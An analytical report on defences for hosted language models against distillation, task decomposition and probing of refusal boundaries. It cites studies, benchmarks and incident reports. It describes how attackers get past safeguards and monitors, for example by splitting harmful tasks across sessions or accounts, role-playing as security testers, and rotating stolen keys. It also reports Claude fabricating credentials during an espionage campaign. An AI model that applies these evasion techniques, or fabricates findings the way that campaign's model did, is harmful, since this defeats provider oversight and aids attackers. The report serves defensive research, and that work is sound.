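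Nobody can solve for the billions of parameters in a large language model from its answers. But Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer expands an internal list of one or two thousand numbers into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. The scores are therefore highly redundant, and the redundancy reveals the layer's size and contents. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting the interface features that had exposed the scores. The restrictions reduced customers' control over outputs, though the layer they protected would be of little use to a copier without the rest of the model.

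Distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its parameters. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues questioned how much of that behaviour it could copy. They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the models' answers, but more targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not much of its knowledge.

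That finding is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of today's campaigns than it may seem. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. The copiers also aimed at narrow abilities such as coding, where their data would cover the task heavily, and imitation worked in such cases even in 2023.

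### How much a student gains

Training on another model's answers has produced clear gains in laboratory tests, though with small models. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) used a teacher that scored 72% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A student with 3 billion parameters scored up to 52% after training on the teacher's traces. The teacher was itself a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much of a leading model's ability a large competitor could obtain.

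Measuring that directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that such training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, which one would expect whether their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract or concentrated on skills that sell.

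CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if they didn't benefit from distillation. This supports the view that they benefit, but it doesn't show how much, since saving a few months would justify the expense even without a large gain in ability.

CNAS also compares the volume of copied tokens with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is hard to interpret because a copier may discard most of what it collects. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, using many tokens to obtain a few good ones. It describes the benefits as very uneven. A developer that lacks a training process for some ability can catch up quickly by copying from the leader in that ability, but may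 gain little in other areas.

### Whether safeguards carry over

A provider's safeguards include the model's trained refusals and separate classifiers that check requests and answers. The classifiers run outside the model, so a student model can't learn them from the original model's answers. The student could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a copier who asks for programming solutions will receive few refusals and can delete them. OpenAI adds that harmless answers may be enough to transfer a dangerous skill, since defending software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge.

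Direct evidence on whether a student model picks up its teacher's other behavior is limited and mixed. Penligent, a vendor's blog, describes a July 2026 study by another vendor, CTGT, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash helped train the open model GPT-OSS-120B in quantitative finance. The student got better at finance, but CTGT found no statistically significant sign that it had adopted the teacher's selective way of answering sensitive prompts. A version trained on hints the student had generated itself did almost as well, so the teacher may not have contributed much of the gain. Penligent also mentions experiments in which students inherited hidden traits from a teacher, even through numbers or code. Training on a model's output can evidently pass on more than the copier intended, but it can't be relied on to pass on refusals.

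The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports an example from Anthropic, which says Z.AI extracted cybersecurity abilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date, able to build working exploits from start to finish. The assessment does not establish how much of this ability came from distillation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a provider's classifiers, even if its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests.

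### Withholding and summarising the reasoning

The simplest defence is to show users a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each do one or the other. Student models still learn from what is left. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on summaries from commercial models and found that the students recovered a meaningful amount of ability. Other researchers have reconstructed useful reasoning from answers and summaries, so a copier can train on something similar to the original trace without seeing it.

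To test how much seeing the exact reasoning helps, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw the answers, tool interactions and reasoning summaries that a normal user sees. According to OKDiario, the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after initial training on examples. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only when it could use the most computing power tested for its answers, and the copy trained on summaries did better when they had less.

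OpenAI reads these results as a sign that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results also suggest that this protection is less effective against a copier that can do a lot of its own reinforcement learning, such as a large developer. Both students in the study had access to the teacher, so it can't show how much either gained over a student without access.

Replacing a model's full reasoning trace with a summary also makes the model less useful to honest users. The full trace helps a programmer find where the model misread the task and helps a researcher judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but a summary may omit the step that went wrong.

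### Tying stored reasoning to its owner

A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning when the next message arrives. To avoid storing that reasoning, OpenAI sends it to the customer's software as an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The software returns the block with each new request. According to Tom's Hardware, the weakness was that the service would accept a block outside the conversation it came from, so operators could try to have a model turn it back into readable text.

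OpenAI and Anthropic have since limited where a block works. OpenAI strengthened the separation between users, workspaces, organisations and model families. In GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, it also bound the reasoning to the history of the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the blocks.

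Encrypting a model's reasoning can make a coalition's many accounts a disadvantage, which few defences do, if the service opens each block only for the organisation that received it. An operator can always pool readable text from many accounts outside the service, but can't pool these encrypted blocks. The operator then has to extract the reasoning within the account where the model wrote it, where the provider's other checks apply.

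The defence also breaks some legitimate uses. Developers edit earlier messages to correct a mistake or shorten a long conversation, and they may switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task. Under the new rules, the model may then have to restart its reasoning, which takes time and tokens. The defence also covers only the services that apply it, and in September OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard.

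### Classifiers for extraction attempts

Even when the reasoning is bound to a conversation, a user can ask the model within that conversation to write it all out. Providers train their models to decline such requests and add classifiers in case the training fails. OpenAI's classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including the data it passes to external tools, where reasoning could also leak.

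OpenAI tested the combined safeguards with automated attacks from six attacker models, which adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts were independent, a copier would need about 500 tries on average to recover reasoning from one earlier request, up from about two, and each failed try would give the provider a chance to notice.

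These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed. The figures exclude any attack that none of the six attacker models found. The test measures whether an attempt extracts the reasoning, not how much a student model could learn from the answers that users are meant to see.

### Anthropic's results of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published results from its live service. According to The Straits Times, the company said the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", a reduction of 90–99%.

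KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures in most detail. Some restrict how reasoning can move:

- With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier context.
- Older models with weaker protections can't reread traces that recent models wrote.
- With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace.

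Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to look for direct and indirect attempts to make a model reveal its full reasoning. Internal and external teams tested the classifier by attacking it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. It runs on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic plans to add it to every future model powerful enough to attract distillers, but not necessarily to less advanced ones. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began, and started charging for some of the requests it blocks.

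Anthropic calls the safety system "roughly as robust" as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. It acknowledges that the measures led it to turn away traffic worth trillions of paid tokens and required some customers to adapt their software to the new handling of reasoning. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that some legitimate requests will fail, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. According to KultureGeek, the company hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the defences.

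Anthropic measured both the reduction and the false positive rate itself, and no independent auditor has checked them. The reduction counts only the extraction that Anthropic knows about, so a copier who escaped notice by sending ordinary-looking requests would make the result look better. Anthropic also saw extraordinary volumes over the summer, and if it compared October with those months, some of the reduction may reflect campaigns that had ended or moved to another provider.

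The two ends of the range would also have quite different effects on a copier. Cutting Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns by 90% would leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Cutting it by 99% would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, less than Epoch AI's estimate. The real remainder would be smaller in both cases, because Lambert's figure covers all kinds of output and Anthropic's percentage applies only to reasoning. But a 90% cut to a very large campaign could still leave a useful training set.

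Despite those reservations, a fall of this size is probably not just a result of how it was measured. The changes blocked a method that Anthropic and OpenAI had both seen operators use, and OpenAI's controlled tests found a similar improvement from similar changes. It is still unknown how much worse the copiers' next models will be, and the copiers can still collect answers, summaries and grades.

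### Answers that train a student badly

A provider could also leave the reasoning visible but change it so that a model trained on it learns little. Savani and colleagues introduced the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, partly because they worried that providers would show users less and less to prevent copying.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It makes two copies of the proxy, nudging one slightly towards worse performance on a chosen task and the other slightly towards better. When the teacher is about to write a token, the provider asks both copies how likely they find each candidate. A token that the worsened copy likes more than the improved one is a token that would harm a student trained on it. In symbols, with *W* for the worsened copy's probabilities, *B* for the improved copy's and ε for the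 size of the nudge, the penalty for token *v* is

Δ(*v*) = [log *W*(*v*) − log *B*(*v*)] / 2ε,

and the service draws the next token with probability proportional to

exp( log *P*(*v*)/τ + λΔ(*v*) ).

The first term keeps the text close to what the teacher would have written, and the usual temperature τ controls how varied it is. The second favours tokens that harm a model trained on them, with a strength λ that the provider sets. The penalty comes from a linear approximation to one step of training, but it has to work over the full training of a different model, so it needed an experimental test.

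The effects carried over to a student from a different model family. When the teacher's accuracy on MMLU fell by 4%, the student's score fell from 52% to as low as 40%. In another comparison, the teacher dropped from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%. Making the student do worse than it would have without any distillation brought the teacher down to about 70%, which would be too large a loss for most services. The two proxy copies also roughly doubled the computation, though a smaller proxy would add less.

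A copier may not train on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues tested student models that gave more weight to the most helpful examples, using only the answers already collected. Against the leading defences, this raised the student models' accuracy by about 50% compared with weighting all examples equally. More elaborate strategies could recover more, so they consider their result a lower bound on what a copier could recover.

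Their mathematics shows why such defences are fragile. Let *v* now stand for the value of an answer to a student. The provider's best defence multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(−λ*v*), so that useful answers become rarer. The student's best response multiplies the weight of each answer it receives by e^(η*v*). The combined result is the original probability times e^((η−λ)*v*). A student that can judge value as the provider does, and sets η equal to λ, recovers the original distribution. It needs more queries to collect enough of the rare useful answers, and pooled querying supplies those extra queries.

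Allouah and colleagues also propose Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation and combines the teacher's predictions with those of a proxy student. It suppresses text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the student does. This favours text the student would probably have produced anyway, from which it should learn little. On a set of school mathematics problems, generation took about 1.6 times as long as normal with this defence, compared with 2.9 times with the leading alternative. Against adaptive students, the alternative lost much of its apparent advantage.

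Altered text can also be detectable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch to another language partway through an English problem. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that a copier can use a small model to flag such traces and then discard them. It proposes altering only a few sentences with unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning, which keeps the text coherent. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that the earlier methods often lost noticeable accuracy when they had a strong effect on students, and tries instead to complicate how the reasoning is presented.

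Ngo and Chattopadhyay use no proxy. They compute a "steering vector" by averaging the difference between the teacher's internal activity when it answers in an awkward style and when it answers normally. Adding the vector while the model writes pushes it towards that style. The four styles are rambling notes, digressions into an irrelevant problem, false starts that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. The service picks among them for each request so that a copier can't learn to remove a single pattern. They report that the method consistently harmed student models while largely preserving correct answers and adding very little computation.

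All of these methods are more promising for visible reasoning than for answers. A provider can make an explanation rambling and still give a correct result. It has much less freedom to change a working program, and none to change a grade, because any change that misleads the student model also makes the grade wrong.

### Watermarks that survive into a student

A watermark may let a model's owner prove later that someone trained on its answers, though it doesn't make them less useful for copying the model. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the service uses the preceding tokens and a secret rule to choose a set of favoured tokens, then makes those slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens and find more than chance would produce.

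A student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a trace of the watermark's word preferences. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting this trace with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A copier can weaken the trace by rewording the answers or mixing in more text from other sources.

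Finding a watermark in a finished model would fill a gap in the public accusations against Chinese developers. Account records can show who collected the answers, and a watermark would show that some answers were used in training, though not how they got there. People publish AI-written text all over the internet, so a developer that never queried the teacher model could still train on its watermarked output. A court would need to know how strong a signal this accidental exposure leaves, and how often the test gives a positive result for a model that had no exposure. The copy may already be in use by the time a court considers the evidence.

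### Secretly degrading suspected copiers' answers

Altering every customer's answers would hurt the whole business, so several proposals would alter only the answers sent to suspected copiers. According to eSecurity Planet, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue for spoiling the answers secretly. A copier whose account is banned learns at once that the provider has found it, and can replace it cheaply. If the provider spoils the answers instead, the copier may keep paying for data and discover the problem only after training on it. The risk of spoiled answers might deter copying even where the provider hasn't detected anything, because the copier would have to check all its data.

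Their case depends on a detector that reliably identifies copiers, and they explicitly leave its accuracy out of scope. In the earlier example of a large service, even a good detector wrongly flagged 1,000 customers. If each asked 50 questions a day and the defence lowered accuracy by one percentage point, those customers would receive 500 more wrong answers a day, with no way to tell which ones they were. Even if every answer stayed correct, customers who pay by the token would be paying for deliberate digressions.

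A wrongly banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal or go to a competitor. A customer who receives degraded answers may blame their own instructions, or use the answers in a product or a medical decision. Researchers who send standard sets of questions to compare models are among those most at risk, because Khilar's detector flagged groups doing this as often as it flagged copying. A provider that secretly degraded their answers would distort published comparisons of its own model.

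Secretly altering answers also fools ordinary customers more easily than the developers it is meant to stop. Chinese developers have the staff and accounts to compare answers and, according to the American agencies, already test them for tampering. Most small businesses have only one account and no reason to suspect that their answers have been altered.

Silently degrading an account's answers is justified only when the evidence would also support a ban, such as when payment records and request patterns tie the account to a known campaign. Even then, a proxy network may be mixing the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers, who would also receive the degraded answers. If an account merely looks suspicious, the provider can openly withhold the model's reasoning or ask for proof of identity. It can also state in its terms that it may alter answers to accounts it has confirmed are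 copying the model. This would keep much of the deterrent effect without making other customers wonder whether their answers are genuine.

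## Assembling a harmful result from answers that are each allowed

Answers that train a student model badly don't stop someone who only wants to read a few correct ones and combine them. In a decomposition attack, the harm comes from combining the answers, so the danger depends on what the coalition already has and what the service adds.

### When the pieces add up

A task can be described as a set *R* of operations, which may be facts to learn or steps to carry out. The coalition starts with a store *K*₀ of what it already knows and can do. Each answer that the service releases adds a set *A*ᵢ to the store, while a refusal or a useless answer adds nothing. After *t* answers the store is

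*K*ₜ = *K*₀ ∪ *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₜ,

and the task succeeds once *K*ₜ contains everything in *R*.

A newspaper's prize crossword is a harmless example. The newspaper runs a chatbot that answers general knowledge questions but refuses to solve the puzzle. A reader has worked out 14 of the 20 answers. She and two friends each ask the chatbot two ordinary questions, on subjects such as a river or a composer, and she uses the answers to fill in the remaining six. The newspaper sees three people who asked two questions each.

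The formula doesn't include the number of accounts, because the reader's store is the same whether one account received all six answers or six accounts received one each. Even a monitor that linked all three friends' accounts would miss the 14 answers the reader already had.

Refusing one piece stops the coalition only if the coalition lacks it, can't get it anywhere else and can't do without it. If the chatbot won't name the river, the reader can look it up in an atlas. Many tasks can also be completed with more than one set of operations.

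Whoever assembles the pieces has to know what belongs in *R* and how they fit together. The crossword grid shows the reader this plan. A person with a harmful project has to already have the plan or get it from a model, and asking for it may reveal their aim.

Treating each piece of a harmful result as either present or absent is a simplification, because some pieces can reveal another that nobody asked for. In a crossword, for example, two solved clues can supply enough crossing letters to make a third answer almost certain.

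### Measuring what safe answers leak

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, found a way to measure this kind of partial knowledge. Most safety tests check whether a model produced a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues measured how much closer a set of answers brought an attacker to a forbidden conclusion, even if every answer was acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct conclusion before seeing the answers, and *q* the probability afterwards. Then

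leakage = *q* log(*q*/*p*).

The factor *q* makes a move from 10% to 90% count a hundred times as much as a move from 0.1% to 0.9%. Without it, the two would count equally, since both are ninefold increases. The weighting is sensible because an attacker who still assigns the right answer a probability below 1% has little to act on.

They tested the idea on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. They kept biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged, and used the same filter to check all of the target model's inputs and outputs. A small attacking model then either split each question into parts or used an automated jailbreak, which tries to make a model break its rules. If the score uses the natural logarithm, going from a blind guess among four options to certainty scores about 1.4.

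In biology, splitting leaked 0.95 on average with one attacking model, against 0.43 for the jailbreak, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. In chemistry, the figures were 0.48 against 0.32 and 0.38 against 0.16, though the first difference could be due to chance. Splitting also raised fewer flags. With the more conspicuous attacking model, the filter raised about one flag for every three split attacks, compared with one or two for every jailbreak.

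Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence that sometimes returns nothing, and does so more often when the worst-case leak is larger. It caps the expected leakage to an attacker who can send only a fixed number of queries. They prove that any defence with such a guarantee makes the model less useful to honest users. If a coalition spreads its queries across accounts that the service can't link, the service can't count the coalition's total, so the cap holds for each account but not for the coalition as a whole.

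### Two models that each pass a safety test

The coalition's other answers may come from a different model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker who can use several models. At each turn, the attacker uses all the outputs so far to pick a model and a prompt, and succeeds if any output meets the malicious goal. A second model helps if the two have different weaknesses, for example if one has the skill but refuses and the other complies but lacks the skill.

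The test used 300 requests for programs that work but contain a deliberate security flaw, with GPT-4 as the judge. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly everything and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, scored 2% when asked directly and 3.3% when it split the task and did every part itself. Together the two models scored 43%. Splitting the task barely helped Llama on its own, so almost all of the gain must have come from combining the models.

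Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. The well-known 43% comes from a model that was nearly useless by itself, which left the most room for improvement. The test questions were also synthetic, and a language model is an imperfect judge of whether code works.

The result still undermines the common practice of testing a model on its own. A developer that tried these requests on Claude 3 Opus alone would have found no successes and called the model safe. Linking accounts wouldn't have solved the problem either, because an attacker can run the weaker model on their own computer, and the stronger model's developer then never receives a malicious request from any account.

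### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Splitting a task proves little if the model would have done the whole task when asked. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing. On such questions, splitting did worse than asking directly. They add that newer models don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published.

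Their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), includes a question only if it meets three conditions:

- Weak models that would willingly answer it get it wrong.
- A strong model with safeguards refuses it.
- Strong models that don't refuse can answer it.

The third condition rules out questions that nobody could answer, so the researchers kept only questions on which three strong models agreed on the answer. About 1% of several thousand machine-written candidates passed every filter, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers made another 15 on cybersecurity. Models' scores on the biology questions closely tracked their general ability in biology, which suggests that the questions are hard because of the biology they require. But the answers counted as correct are only those the three models agreed on, and no laboratory checked them.

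The benchmark measures uplift, the help that the strong model adds to what the attacker could do without it:

uplift = (success rate of the attack) − (success rate of the weak model alone).

A weak model that guesses among four options scores about 25%, so if an attack using a strong model reaches 50%, the uplift is about 25 points.

The researchers gave each method the same budget of queries to the strong model. The table's jailbreak column shows the best result from four jailbreak methods against that model, which slightly favours jailbreaks. The last column shows results for the researchers' improved version of decomposition.

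| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |

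Decomposition clearly beat every jailbreak on GPT-5, and its improved version did the same on o3. On GPT-4o and the two Claude models, the best methods of each kind performed about equally well, and on o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro the jailbreaks did better. The paper also claims the best result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one jailbreak scores slightly higher in its own table. GPT-5 was the model that resisted jailbreaks best. If that pattern holds for newer models, training a model to refuse more reliably will stop jailbreaks sooner than it stops decomposition.

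GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces, so an attacker would have collected many refusals. A service could treat a run of refusals as a warning if it knew that they all went to the same party. The 91 tasks of Sun and colleagues are a stricter test, because every piece had to be allowed.

The other half of the benchmark measures how easily a monitor can spot the attack. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An off-the-shelf safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of split tasks. After training on examples of both attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. The acceptable prompts were also pieces of WMDP questions, so the test is harder than picking an attack out of everyday traffic, but it is a fair test of telling harmful requests from closely matched benign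 ones.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tried a stateful monitor, which keeps each user's most suspicious prompts so far, rather than the most recent, and has a language model judge them together. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier. Users who sent mostly innocent requests still drove up the false positive rate.

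This monitor works only if the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one user. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could rotate accounts, but reply that new accounts cost money, take effort to create, and may look unusual. That is reasonable for a long campaign, but a task that needs four pieces needs at most four accounts. The 2026 agent test by Brown, Bhargav and others does not depend on tracing queries to one user, because it compares requests across accounts.

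### What attackers have done in practice

Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected AI session logs that attackers had left exposed online. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos reported in August 2026 that attackers got past safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* leads with that finding, but Talos lists splitting as one method among several and doesn't count how often anyone used it. A much simpler method, claiming to own the system under attack, was among the most common, and the model often accepted the claim.

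The study's clearest example of splitting a task is Hephaestus, a toolkit that carried out intrusions unattended over several months. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused.

Talos's study is good evidence that attackers split work across sessions, but it provides no evidence about whether they use separate accounts. The logs came from the attackers' machines, not from the providers' account records, and Talos doesn't say which accounts the sessions ran under. The sample also includes only people who carelessly left their logs exposed. Someone who takes the trouble to keep several unconnected accounts may be less likely to make that mistake.

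In one of the logs, someone with little programming knowledge, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the real purpose became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more capable attacker, which the company believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group's software divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and combined the results across sessions over several days.

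Besides splitting up the task, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, so it is unclear from this campaign how far splitting alone would have got them.

Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, so there were several. It doesn't say how many, or whether the group spread any single intrusion across more than one. The description would fit equally well if a few operators had each run whole intrusions from their own account. In that case, a monitor that judged all of an account's sessions together could have caught them. Sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second, exposed the group.

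A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closer to pooled querying. The politically motivated hacker with stolen API keys used software that rotated among them, so the hacker's requests reached Anthropic under several unrelated customers' names and blended in with those customers' own requests. Anthropic still found the hacker, and it doesn't say that the hacker divided a task among the keys to hide its purpose.

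There is therefore little public evidence of attackers dividing one harmful task among separate accounts. This is only weakly reassuring, because a provider that couldn't link the accounts wouldn't know there was a case to report.

### When splitting a task makes a difference

Many fragments are easy to find without an AI model. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite the attack as a case of misuse spread over innocent-looking queries. But anyone can look up a state's fireworks law, and nothing in their account suggests that he was deliberately splitting a task the model had refused. In the formula, such an answer adds something to the store that the attacker could have found without the model.

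What attackers can already get from open models matters even more, and BSD measures this directly. Its main results show uplift over a small model that could do little better than guess. When the researchers gave the attacker a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, it answered 73% of the biology questions alone. Splitting the questions and sending the pieces to GPT-5 also gave 73%, so GPT-5 added nothing measurable. Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to gain far more, 37 points from GPT-5, but it had scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker can train those refusals out of an open model, so much of that gain can't be attributed to the hosted model.

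Open models have improved since. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can build working exploits from start to finish, so someone who can run it has less reason to split a cyberattack into pieces for a hosted model. Cisco Talos watched one attacker give up on a model that kept refusing and switch to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. If open models can complete a task, a provider that blocks every fragment of it will mostly inconvenience its own customers.

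According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers in the Talos study still relied mostly on closed models. This may partly reflect where Talos found its logs, since it mainly names tools built around closed models. But hosted models also have advantages that a test of knowledge doesn't measure. The provider's hardware may run a model a hundred times faster than an attacker could run the same model at home, and the hosted version may come with better tools.

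The espionage campaign shows how much speed and labour can matter when knowledge isn't scarce. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, which other attackers could also have downloaded. Claude operated them against many targets at once, which would otherwise have taken a team of experienced people. For attacks like this, *R* consists mostly of tasks that a textbook can't carry out. Such attacks also take many requests, which gives the provider more to detect than a handful of questions would.

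The attacker must also be able to plan the work and combine the results. Better planning alone can help. BSD trained the small attacking model to divide questions better and let it use more pieces, and its success against o3 rose from 52% to 69%. The training hadn't taught the model any more biology, and it did no better than before when it had no strong model to ask.

The field reports seem to conflict on how much skill this takes. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices got working tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built very effective ones. Anthropic, which studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The findings are easier to reconcile if orchestration is itself a skill, since knowing which jobs to hand out and noticing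 when a result is wrong both take some understanding of the work.

Attackers have less need to develop that skill themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the espionage group's way of working, and that free software reproduces much of it. In another group it investigated, a lead AI agent divided the work and assigned it to other agents. A provider has a much better chance of recognising the aim if it hosts the model behind the lead agent, because it then receives the plan as well as the separate tasks. If the attacker runs the lead agent on their own machine, the provider receives only the tasks.

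An attacker who combines answers also has to check them. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. An attacker can test a stolen password in seconds, but checking a claim about biology may take a laboratory and weeks of work. A collection of plausible answers, or a good score on a multiple-choice test, is therefore further from a usable result in biology than in hacking.

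A provider therefore gains most by withholding the few pieces of information that an attacker needs and can't easily find elsewhere. Fewer people ask for these than for common pieces, so refusing them affects fewer people. But the legitimate users who ask for such specialised knowledge are often researchers working on vaccines or security flaws, and they may have no other source either.

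## Probing a model to learn what it refuses

A service that withholds only a few dangerous pieces of information has to draw a line between those and everything else. Customers can't see the line, but they can test it by sending requests and noting which ones the service answers. A prober, someone who wants to get past the safeguard, can send these requests through many accounts and collect the results in one place.

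### What one refusal reveals

A decision to answer or block is a yes or a no, so the prober learns at most one bit of information from it. If a request passes with probability *a*, the average is

H(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*).

A prober whose requests pass half the time learns one bit of information from each decision. At a pass rate of 10% the average falls to 0.47 bits, and at 0.2% to about 0.02, because the prober learns very little from a block it expected. A stricter safeguard therefore lets less through and also slows the prober's learning.

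Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how much someone can achieve using only these yes-or-no decisions. Their main example was a spammer who has one message that a filter blocks and another that it lets through. The spammer can submit any message and see whether the filter blocks it. Every change to the ideal sales pitch makes it less effective, so the spammer wants the most effective version that passes, and finding it doesn't require a complete model of the filter.

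A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous, the spammer can get as close as they like to the passing message that needs the least change, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. When each feature is simply present or absent, like a word, finding out whether a particular feature matters at all can be computationally intractable, but the spammer can still efficiently find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the approach to a broader family of filters, again without reconstructing the boundary.

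Some filters are hard to probe. Lowd and Meek describe one that lets through only two messages, so a spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. A filter that strict would be unusable for email or for a general-purpose AI model.

A language model's safeguards aren't linear, and outsiders don't know which features they respond to, so these query counts don't apply to them. But the work shows that a prober can succeed with partial knowledge of a safeguard. The query counts are also totals, so it makes no difference which account sends each query.

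### How many blocks a prober can expect

Suppose that each try passes with probability *a*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *R* tries is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*R*.

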